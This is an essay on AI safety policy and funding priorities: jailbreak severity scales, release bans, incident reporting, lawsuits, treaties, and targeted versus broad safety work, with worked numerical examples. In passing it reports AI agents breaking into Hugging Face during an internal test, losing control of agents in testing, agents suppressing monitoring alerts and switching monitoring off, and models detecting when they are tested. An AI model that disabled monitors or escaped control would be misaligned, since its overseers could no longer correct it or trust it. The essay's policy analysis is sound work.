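Nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a *jailbreak* (a way round a model's safeguards) must be to justify a ban. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on at least the first criterion.

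The legal basis for the ban was also unclear. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that it was probably a 2018 export law, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence. The department has often used that law for chips bound for China. Another Just Security article argues that the government would need a law from Congress to create a general licensing system. A White House official denied that the government approves releases at all, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported in October that the framework was still secret.

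This system has three large gaps as a way to strengthen oversight. It measures only skill at cyberattacks, so it is closer to targeted work than to the broad duty that campaigners want. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the system also exempts American models whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can recall those models once they are released. Finally, the system applies only before a release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a check before release would have come too late.

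The system may not slow the race much either. OpenAI waited 12 days for permission to launch GPT-5.6 broadly, but a company can keep training its next model while it waits.

### Disclosure and incident reports

Reporting laws let regulators, customers and other developers learn about a problem while it is still small, but they don't stop a developer from doing anything. California's law on the most capable models, in force since January 2026, generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's limit is 72 hours. The EU's deadlines depend on the harm, as described earlier.

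The best evidence for compulsory reporting comes from California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November over the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The two totals may not cover quite the same things, and no court has ruled on the claim. But if the claim is even roughly right, the public knew of only about a third of the incidents, even though OpenAI had published unusually detailed reports. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, concludes that voluntary reports are insufficient and wants compulsory reporting, powers to investigate and more information about how companies use models internally.

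Existing laws are weak on developers' internal use of AI. California requires developers to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, and to report some cases in which a model deceives its developer. It doesn't clearly require them to report a break-in that hurts nobody.

A duty to report incidents can also discourage companies from looking for them. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and will therefore appear less safe. Lawmakers would need to require monitoring as well as reporting.

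Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries assessed in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Companies may also fight disclosure in court. xAI sued to block a different Californian law, which requires developers to reveal what data they train on, because it considers that information a trade secret (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025).

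### Lawsuits

The threat of a lawsuit gives a company a financial reason to be careful, even if no regulator has written a rule for the situation. California's case against OpenAI relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The state is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and take any profits made by breaking the law. It is also seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company.

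The size of the fine depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 incidents once for each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If it counted a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion. A court order to monitor every test could matter more than either fine.

According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesman objected that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the company's published investigations and stronger safeguards. OpenAI had announced many of these before the state opened its investigation in September, so those aren't evidence that lawsuits work. The complaint also cites OpenAI's October report that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring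 off.

Liability is weakest as a deterrent against the worst disasters. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a one in 100 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage to society is $100 billion, but the company can lose no more than its $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion. Economists call this the *judgment-proof problem*. Lawsuits are better suited to smaller accidents, but these suits may also make a catastrophe less likely if they force companies to fix failures, such as unmonitored tests, that could contribute to one.

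### Outside evaluators

An evaluator from outside the company has less reason to overlook bad news, but needs access, skill and some way to make the results affect decisions. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before its release. None of them found a technique that unlocked a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Three days after the release, the American government ordered access suspended because of one narrow jailbreak.

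Governments don't always have people who can interpret such results. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by the business news site PYMNTS, said officials had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts needed for the work. He called the outcome an "almost vibes-based system".

Earlier testing agreements had other weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a government standards agency's agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements did not require anyone to publish the results and did not cover every leading developer. METR's investigation of OpenAI was more open but depended on the company's goodwill.

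The Massachusetts provision on independent testing would deal with some of these problems if it became law. A legal right of entry would also help reduce racing, because a developer that takes precautions could be more confident that its rivals were taking them too.

### Agreements between companies and states

In late September 2026, AI executives signed a "morally binding" accord to police themselves after a meeting at the White House (Euronews, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026). A moral obligation is easy to drop when a rival pulls ahead. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause that same year, citing competition.

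On 9 November, President Macron of France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries and ten companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The declaration stayed open to new signatories (Anadolu Ajansı (2026), in *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*). The Dutch government's copy lists nine countries, including Britain and Japan (Government.nl (2026), in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*).

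Parts of the text are quite strong. The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Developers also promise to have a way to shut down models they control, even during training and internal use, which would cover tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

The wording on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices", so a company could keep its promise by carrying on as before. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk and leaves developers to decide what to do. The French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth.

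The US and China, the two countries that matter most to the race, have put even less in writing. After presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, made a non-binding call for a global framework with independent oversight within a year.

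### A treaty that held and one that failed

In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. None of them has carried out such a test since. They could detect each other's atmospheric tests from far away, partly from the fallout, so anyone who cheated would probably have been caught.

The treaty did not end the nuclear arms race. The three countries couldn't agree on inspections for underground tests, so they left those tests out of the ban and went on testing underground for decades. France and China never signed, and they kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively.

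The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was more ambitious because it banned the weapons themselves, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit the military's role until 1992.

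Rivals can see when a company releases an AI model, but outsiders can't easily tell how it trains models or uses them internally. An agreement on releases could therefore hold fairly well while the race continued inside companies. An agreement on internal work would need inspectors with access to company records. Qiao and colleagues, whose project brings together Chinese and Western experts, want countries to coordinate these checks. Their assessment found that most of the 24 countries it covered were weak at verification.

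### The political cost of broad measures

A named danger is easier to legislate against than a general condition. President Biden signed a wide-ranging order on safe and trustworthy AI in October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on his first day in office in January 2025. In June 2026, he brought back some similar tasks in an order mainly about cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift of focus from AI safety to security. The repeal had a lot to do with a change of party, so it isn't a clean test. Still, only a frightening demonstration of one skill persuaded an administration that disliked AI regulation to test models.

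State laws could be fragile too. Congress rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, *Regulating AI*, 2026), but the law firm Pillsbury describes a newer bipartisan draft that would temporarily override some state laws. *Regulating AI* also found that reports from 18 state AI committees consistently stressed benefits more than risks.

Another objection is that rules protect the biggest companies. A $5 million audit would cost a company with $10 billion in revenue 0.05% of that revenue, but it would cost a start-up with $20 million in revenue 25%. Lawmakers can address this by applying the rules only to the most capable models, as the Massachusetts provision would. However, large companies may still write the standards, and Anthropic's partners in drafting the jailbreak scale include three of the world's largest technology companies. In Armstrong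 and colleagues' model, having fewer competitors makes the race safer, but the experts in the Delphi survey rated concentration of power as one of the most likely causes of catastrophe.

Oversight also gives power to whoever carries it out. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that officials could use their control over a company's revenue to restrict speech. Both groups object mainly to secret decisions by the president's staff. The Center wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, with published reasons and a right to go to court. Anthropic also supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and fair.

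### Would rules hand the lead to careless rivals?

*From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk-intelligence company RANE, warns that limits on American models could slow innovation and give Chinese rivals a victory. Armstrong and colleagues' race model shows when this should worry people concerned about safety. In its two-team example with full enmity and unknown capabilities, each team chose a safety level of 0.5. A law could set a minimum of 0.8 for one or both teams.

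| Situation | Team A's safety | Team B's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| The law covers both teams | 0.8 | 0.8 | 20% |
| The law covers only A, and B adapts | 0.8 | 0.69 | 27% |
| No law, and B is always careless | 0.5 | 0.2 | 73% |
| The law covers only A, and B is always careless | 0.8 | 0.2 | 75% |

A law that covers only team A still cuts the risk of a disaster from 50% to 27% if team B fears one. Team B can then win while taking fewer safety shortcuts, so it becomes more careful too. It wins 61% of the time, which is bad for team A's country but not for safety. If team B is careless whatever happens, the law slightly raises the risk by making team B more likely to win.

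So the objection depends on how rivals would respond, and nobody knows how Chinese companies would. Qiao and colleagues' report, whose contributors include staff from Alibaba Cloud and Baidu, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, but it states that it doesn't represent any company's position. The model also leaves out military advantage, which may matter more to governments than the safety of the race.

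### Removing a pressure or adding a treatment

Rose was more willing to presume a measure safe if it removed a harmful exposure than if it added something new. Some measures against racing come close to removing a harmful exposure. For example, if all leading developers had to monitor their internal tests, none could gain time by leaving the monitors off. This requirement would use some computing power, but it wouldn't block customers' requests or give officials a say over what a model may be used for.

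A power to stop releases is more like a drug, which may be necessary in an emergency but has side effects. In June, these included more blocked requests from ordinary programmers and 19 days without Fable 5. The Congressional Research Service also says that storing sensitive details about models in government systems could attract attackers. By Rose's rule, people who want such a power should have to show that it prevents more harm than it causes, and the withdrawal of Fable 5 is poor evidence that it does.

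The rule is harder to apply to racing as a whole. Unlike tobacco smoke, which has almost no benefits, competition also produces better medicines, cheaper models and some safety research, so nobody can presume that removing it would be harmless. Removing a particular advantage, such as the time a company saves by skipping a test, is easier to justify than slowing everything down.

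## How should money and people be divided?

A government can pass a law and pay for laboratory tests in the same year, but someone still has to decide where each extra grant or researcher goes. The philosopher Nick Beckstead set out a version of this choice in his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), which asked how people alive today could best influence the very distant future. He distinguished targeted attempts, such as stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth, from broad ones, such as better education for talented young people, with a spectrum in between. In a July 2013 talk, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, he described the broad option as improving humanity's capacity to deal with many possible challenges.

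Beckstead didn't take a side, writing that nobody knew how broad or narrow the best approaches were and that, as far as he knew, nobody was seriously investigating the question.

Beckstead's "broad" also covers much more than broad AI safety work does. A law requiring outsiders to audit AI developers is broad compared with a biology filter, but narrow compared with improving schools. Some arguments about his choice therefore don't apply to this one.

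### The argument from track record

People who favour broad work often argue that anyone in the past would have been bad at choosing specific targets. *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, an entry in the EA Forum's encyclopedia, quotes several versions of this argument. In Beckstead's version, someone in 1500 reads a novel featuring a telephone and wants future people to have good long-distance communication. He would waste his time drafting telephone designs, and would do better to become a teacher or defend science against its political and religious enemies.

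Brian Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800, who would almost certainly have backed the wrong specific issue but might have guessed that peace, wisdom and good institutions would matter. Gwern Branwen describes an Englishman in 1500 who decides that preventing the end of the world is the most important task, and so spends his life studying the Devil.

The entry also gives two replies by Toby Ord. The first is that most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the twentieth century, so people can target specific threats in a way they couldn't in 1500. This seems right. Someone who chose in 1950 to work on the danger of nuclear war would have chosen well, and Beckstead's own list of things that have reduced existential risk includes smaller nuclear arsenals, tracking large asteroids and better disease surveillance.

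The historical examples also look centuries ahead. Tomasik doubts that anyone can pick a concrete issue "more than a few decades out", but a company deciding whether to put a biology filter on next year's model has a much easier prediction to make. (Easier, but not easy. Few people in early 2026 would have put mathematical flaws in today's encryption at the top of their list.)

Ord also replies that broad work already receives tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work, so even people who think broad work is somewhat better should fund targeted work. This is a strong argument against giving to a general education charity but a weak one against funding independent audits of AI developers, because government spending on schools and economic growth doesn't pay for audits.

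Another difficulty is that nobody may know whether very broad work helps or harms. Beckstead roughly calculated the effect of the world developing slightly faster, so that it got through a dangerous century in 99 years. He assumed a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers, a 1% chance that such a war became a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that this caused extinction. If the faster century cut the chance of war by a hundredth, the risk of extinction would fall by one in 100 million. He put humanity's expected future at 10 billion years, so that reduction was worth 100 years. But he admitted that a similar calculation could show a loss of 100 years. Such a loss is easy to imagine with AI, since faster development might leave less time for safety work.

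The encyclopedia entry distinguishes the number of *paths* by which a piece of work could do good from the number of *steps* along each path. Promoting peace has many long paths, while giving out bed nets has one short path. Work with many paths doesn't always need many steps, though people tend to assume it does. A developer can turn on monitoring for all its internal tests this week, and that may catch a cyberattack, an escape attempt or a cheating model. An international treaty on AI may help against just as many dangers, but only after negotiation, ratification, inspection and enforcement.

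A plan with more steps is less likely to work because the steps' chances of success multiply. If each step has an 80% chance of success, a one-step plan works 80% of the time and a five-step plan works 33% of the time.

### Layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the budget in a different way. They describe three layers of defence. *Prevention* stops a catastrophe from starting, *response* stops it from becoming global, and *resilience* keeps some people alive and able to rebuild. A danger causes extinction only if it gets through all three, so its probability is

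*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the chance that it gets past prevention, *g* the chance that it then gets past response, and *e* the chance that it then gets past resilience. Take a danger with *c* = 10%, *g* = 20% and *e* = 5%, which gives *p* = 0.1%. Halving any one of the three halves *p*. Cutting *c* by four percentage points removes 40% of the risk, whereas cutting *e* by four points removes 80%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to ask which probability they can halve most often for the money, not which they can cut by the most points.

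They conclude that a large enough budget should usually go to all three layers, because the cheapest improvements to any one layer run out and the next pound then does more good elsewhere. They make an exception when a layer can't do much. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, little can stop the damage from becoming global, so they would put the money into deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

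An AI system that is trying to wipe people out may be another exception, because if it were more capable than its opponents, it could anticipate the later layers. That makes it more important to prevent such a system from existing than it is with a virus, which doesn't plan, so vaccines and ventilation can still work after it has begun to spread. The third layer also matters less if the aim is to avoid catastrophes that kill millions of people, because the catastrophe has already happened by the time that layer is needed.

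A layer can contain both targeted and broad work. Asteroid deflection is targeted prevention, and emergency food is broad resilience. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also discuss conditions that weaken every layer, such as bad global governance. They illustrate this with the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at one airport sent planes to another, which became so crowded that aircraft couldn't use their usual separate routes for taxiing and take-off, and two of them collided on the runway. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call it "an open and important question" whether the next pound should go to specific risks, clusters of risks or underlying risk factors.

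### Vulnerability and resilience

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that researchers have focused too much on specific dangers. Experts on natural disasters usually break a risk into four parts: the hazard, the vulnerability of whatever it hits, the exposure of one to the other, and the response. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, the script of a talk that makes a similar argument, explains the first three with a peanut allergy. The peanut is the hazard, the allergy is the vulnerability, and being in the same room with the peanut is the exposure.

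In a cyberattack on a hospital, the hazard might be a model that can write attack code, the vulnerability might be an unpatched software flaw, and the exposure might be the hospital's internet connection. AI safety work often concentrates on the model, but patching the flaw or taking the most important machines offline would also stop the attack.

Cremer and Kemp argue that small hazards can do enormous damage when vulnerability is high, as when a modest volcanic eruption hits critical infrastructure. They warn that a field searching for the single hazard that could kill everyone "will end up writing science fiction". They also worry that governments can use a frightening threat to justify emergency powers, and cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where leaders had used more such powers, even after accounting for the size of the disaster. That risk applies to both kinds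 of AI work, since a government could abuse either a general power to block models or a power aimed at bioweapons.

They don't want people to stop studying hazards, and the talk also recommends both approaches. But if everything interacts with everything else, a funder has thousands of vulnerabilities to choose from, which makes it hard to decide what to do first. The talk concedes that one way of applying its view, staying within limits known to be safe, gives little help in setting priorities.

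Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity, and that its effects will take decades to spread. Factories had electric power for nearly 40 years before it greatly raised their output, because the owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor want resilience to be the main approach to catastrophic risk. They say drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

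Their case for a slow spread is good where hospitals, banks and regulators have to decide whether to trust a system. It doesn't apply to an attacker, who can use a new model the day it comes out. They also expect risks to come mainly from using AI, not from developing it, yet OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. These points weaken the argument that there is plenty of time, but not the argument for resilience, which people would need even sooner if AI moves fast.

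### The case for AI's own technical problems

Others would put most of the effort into the technical problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. Ord gives them much of their argument. He considers AI the largest source of existential risk this century, and Cremer and Kemp note that his book recommends research on aligned AI in preference to delaying or stopping its development. (They criticise him for it.)

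The best argument for this view is that nobody will solve the problem by accident. Better government, stronger hospitals and a calmer relationship between the US and China would all be welcome, but none of them would let a developer detect whether a model is hiding what it can do. Somebody has to invent a method for that, which may take years, and a last-minute programme might fail however much money it had.

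This work also depends on predicting the future, though. Researchers at Anthropic say it is hard to find concrete technical projects to do today, because the world will already look radically different by the time AI poses a substantial risk of catastrophe. A method that works on current models may not work on the models that exist then.

Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, objects to letting one extreme scenario, extinction caused by a superintelligent AI, dominate AI safety. She wants basic safeguards for any AI used where safety or people's rights are at stake, and a confidential database of near misses like aviation's. She answers the objection that such measures won't scale up to superintelligence by arguing that early aircraft inspections grew into today's strict rules over decades. But aviation learned those rules from crashes, and nobody could learn from an extinction,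 so her approach is much better suited to dangers that give some warning.

### A worked example

Suppose experts have named three threat scenarios for the coming decade, with probabilities of 4% for A, 3% for B and 2% for C. Scenarios that nobody has named add another 3%. At most one scenario can happen, so the total risk is 12%. These numbers are invented.

Suppose a funder can afford either of two programmes. The targeted programme halves the risk from scenario A, which lowers total risk by 2 percentage points. The broad programme cuts the risk from every scenario by 15%, including the unnamed ones, which lowers the total by 1.8 points. Doing both would lower it by 3.5 points instead of 3.8, because the broad programme would have less of the risk from A left to cut.

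This is the break-even rule from medicine with scenarios in place of patients, and the two programmes are so close that the answer depends on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Points saved by halving one scenario | Points saved by cutting everything by 15% |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Unnamed scenarios add 6% instead of 3% | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| The same, but the targeted programme has an 80% chance of working and the broad one 30% | 1.6 | 0.68 |
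| As in the first row, but the funder can't tell which named scenario is biggest and picks one at random | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The chance of success affects the comparison most. If the targeted programme has an 80% chance of success and the broad one has 30%, the unnamed scenarios would have to add about 27% for the broad programme to match the targeted one. People who favour broad work therefore need to point to a measure that is likely to work, usually one with few steps, as well as to unknown dangers.

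The last row shows how much is lost when a funder can't rank the scenarios. That funder should choose the broad programme, which saves 1.8 points. If researchers could show that A was the biggest, the funder would switch to the targeted programme and save 2. The research would therefore be worth 0.2 points, a tenth as much as the targeted programme, although it wouldn't block any attacks directly.

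The table also assumes that the broad programme works equally well on every scenario. If it did nothing about the unnamed scenarios, it would save only 1.35 points in the first row. An audit that checks for a fixed list of dangers could easily have that weakness.

Cremer and Kemp would object to the whole exercise because they think numbers make guesses about catastrophe look more precise than they are. They are right that nobody should read the table as a forecast. But a funder who writes down no numbers still has to choose, and will rely on the same guesses without showing them to anyone.

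### What the next grant adds

The example so far treats each programme as all or nothing. Now suppose the funder has four equal grants. Each grant spent on A cuts the remaining risk from A by a quarter, and each one spent on broad work cuts all remaining risk by 5%. Nobody has a good remedy for B or C yet.

| Grants for A | Broad grants | Points saved |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2.73 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.80 |
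| 2 | 2 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.57 |
| 0 | 4 | 2.23 |

The first grant for A saves a full point, while a first broad grant would save 0.6. By the fourth grant, a broad one would save more than another for A (0.48 points versus 0.42). Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use this reasoning to recommend spreading money across their three layers.

The first three rows differ by at most 0.07 points, so a funder who was unsure between them could pick any one, and a long argument about whether the right share is 50% or 75% would hardly be worth having. The worst mistake is to put everything into the weaker option, which is broad work here but would be targeted work if the remedy for A were weaker.

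Some projects don't fit this pattern, because a small amount of money achieves nothing. A campaign for a law may fail if it gets half the money it needs, and a trial half the necessary size may produce another inconclusive result, like Active Site's. In those cases, it is better to fund one project fully than to half-fund two.

### Time, and who can do the work

A programme can prevent only catastrophes that would happen after it takes effect. Suppose the risk in the first version of the example is spread evenly over ten years. A filter that takes one year to build covers the other nine, so halving A saves 1.8 points. If a law takes four years to pass and enforce, it covers six years and saves 1.08 points. If most of the danger falls in the first three years, the law will save almost nothing.

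This result can reverse if the filter doesn't last. If it fails after three years because attackers have got around it or moved to other models, it would save only 0.6 points, and the law would do better despite coming later. A funder could sensibly pay for the filter now and start on the law at the same time, since waiting until the filter fails would leave a gap of several years.

People are harder to move around than money because their skills are specialized. A virologist who can design a good test of whether a model helps someone grow a pathogen might be a mediocre lobbyist. Beckstead said that his conclusions were about priorities for the world as a whole, and that the best choice for a particular person could be quite different. Even if the world needed twice as much broad work, that virologist should probably stay in the laboratory.

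Organisations also have different powers. Only a developer can turn on monitors inside its own network, and only a government can require every developer to do so. A charitable foundation can do neither, but it can fund research that no company would profit from and that governments don't yet know about.

Benjamin Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, suggests that when people disagree about the big questions, they look for work that would help, or at least do no harm, whether or not one thinks AI development should pause. They would then choose the most neglected of that work. This favours incident reporting and better security over trying to stop or win the AI race. The drawback is that some of the most valuable work may be contested. Someone who is confident, with good reason, that a pause would help shouldn't drop the idea merely because others disagree.

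### Where the money goes now

Published funding figures are incomplete, and some are old. Cremer and Kemp wrote in 2024 that institutions concerned with existential risk had received hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists, which covers nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. The British government announced £100 million in April 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million for an American equivalent in 2024. In February 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited applications for about $40 million in grants for technical safety research.

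None of these figures separates targeted from broad work. The British institute tests models for dangerous biological skills, which is targeted, but it has also measured how often models cheat, which affects the tests for every threat. Most of Open Philanthropy's $40 million would count as targeted if alignment research does. The figures also leave out developers' own spending, which could be larger than all the rest. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, which suggests a very large bill.

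Spending on AI safety is small next to spending on AI itself. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say in the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, that this year's investment in AI is on track to exceed the yearly output of one of the world's 30 largest economies. If both kinds of safety work are short of money, a new grant for one could come out of the budget for building the next AI model instead of the other's funding.

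Published research is another rough measure of how effort is divided. Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. About two-thirds proposed or tested a concrete way to reduce some risk. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction, the extreme scenario that Kasirzadeh thinks dominates public debate. But the review leaves out work that companies and nonprofits publish without peer review, which includes much of the research on catastrophic risk, and it doesn't measure how much funding each paper had.

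### General defences

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) reports that misuse of AI has grown steeply, especially for cyberattacks, and that people can consistently get round developers' safeguards on models with dangerous biological and chemical capabilities. Organisations that might be attacked therefore need their own defences.

Ordinary security practice is a good example of a general defence. Installing updates promptly, protecting accounts with more than a password and keeping backups all work whether the intruder is a criminal, a foreign state or an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. Defenders don't have to predict which model the attacker will use. These measures are only moderately broad, because they cover several threat scenarios but would do nothing about a biological virus.

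Good practice protects only the organisations that follow it, though. Suppose it stops 95% of attacks on those organisations, and 60% of organisations follow it. Out of 100 attacks, 43 will succeed. If AI triples the number of attacks, 129 will succeed, and about 90% of organisations would have to follow good practice to bring the number back down to 43. Even with a very effective defence, successful attacks can increase if AI makes attacks more common faster than organisations adopt the defence.

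Ordinary precautions may also be less effective against the most skilled intruders, whose attacks are the hardest to notice and the most likely to end in catastrophe. And they cannot make up for a flaw in the mathematics of encryption.

General defences are harder to build against some other threats. Fitting new ventilation in every school and office in a country would take at least several years, whereas a company can update its software overnight. The cheapest general defence against biological weapons may be to stop attackers earlier, before they have a weapon. Bengio and colleagues' Singapore Consensus recommends that companies around the world screen orders for synthetic DNA, which would obstruct an attacker regardless of which AI model had helped.

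The statement also shows expert opinion moving towards resilience. Its 2025 edition had three research areas: assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 edition added societal resilience as a fourth, because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI developers and government institutes. They did not say what share of the money should go to resilience.

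### How each kind of work helps the other

A filter on a company's own model can't keep a dangerous skill away from attackers for long. The Singapore Consensus estimates that downloadable models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If a closed model gains a new skill at cyberattacks and its developer blocks it perfectly, attackers may still get a similar skill within a year from a downloadable model whose safeguards they can remove. The delay of 3 to 12 months is valuable only if software companies use it to find and fix the flaws first.

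The same models can help with the repairs. Bengio and colleagues report that new AI tools have raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. They also call for research on faster patching, especially for critical infrastructure, because finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them could help attackers.

Targeted research can also make racing less dangerous. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* describes a hope that careful developers will band together until they outnumber the careless ones and can slow or stop them, using shared standards and monitoring. Alignment research would help by making caution easier and cheaper. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, this would mean that a given level of safety slowed a team down less, so the team would have less to gain by cutting corners. Research on specific threats would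 help persuade careless developers that the danger is real.

Broad work also helps targeted work by getting people to use what researchers have invented. Suppose a test catches 80% of models with dangerous biological capabilities, and half of all developers run it. If the dangerous models are spread evenly among developers, the test catches 40% of them. Improving the test to 90% would raise that to 45%, while a law that got every developer to run the existing test would raise it to 80%. If every developer already ran a test that caught only a tenth of dangerous models, the money should instead go to biologists to improve the test.

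The Singapore Consensus has examples of both situations. It says the science of dealing with AI-generated images of child sexual abuse is comparatively mature, but the field still needs common standards, adoption and safeguards that people can't easily strip out. Researchers still need evaluations that work on models that can tell when someone is testing them. A law requiring every developer to run today's tests would help with the first problem much more than with the second.
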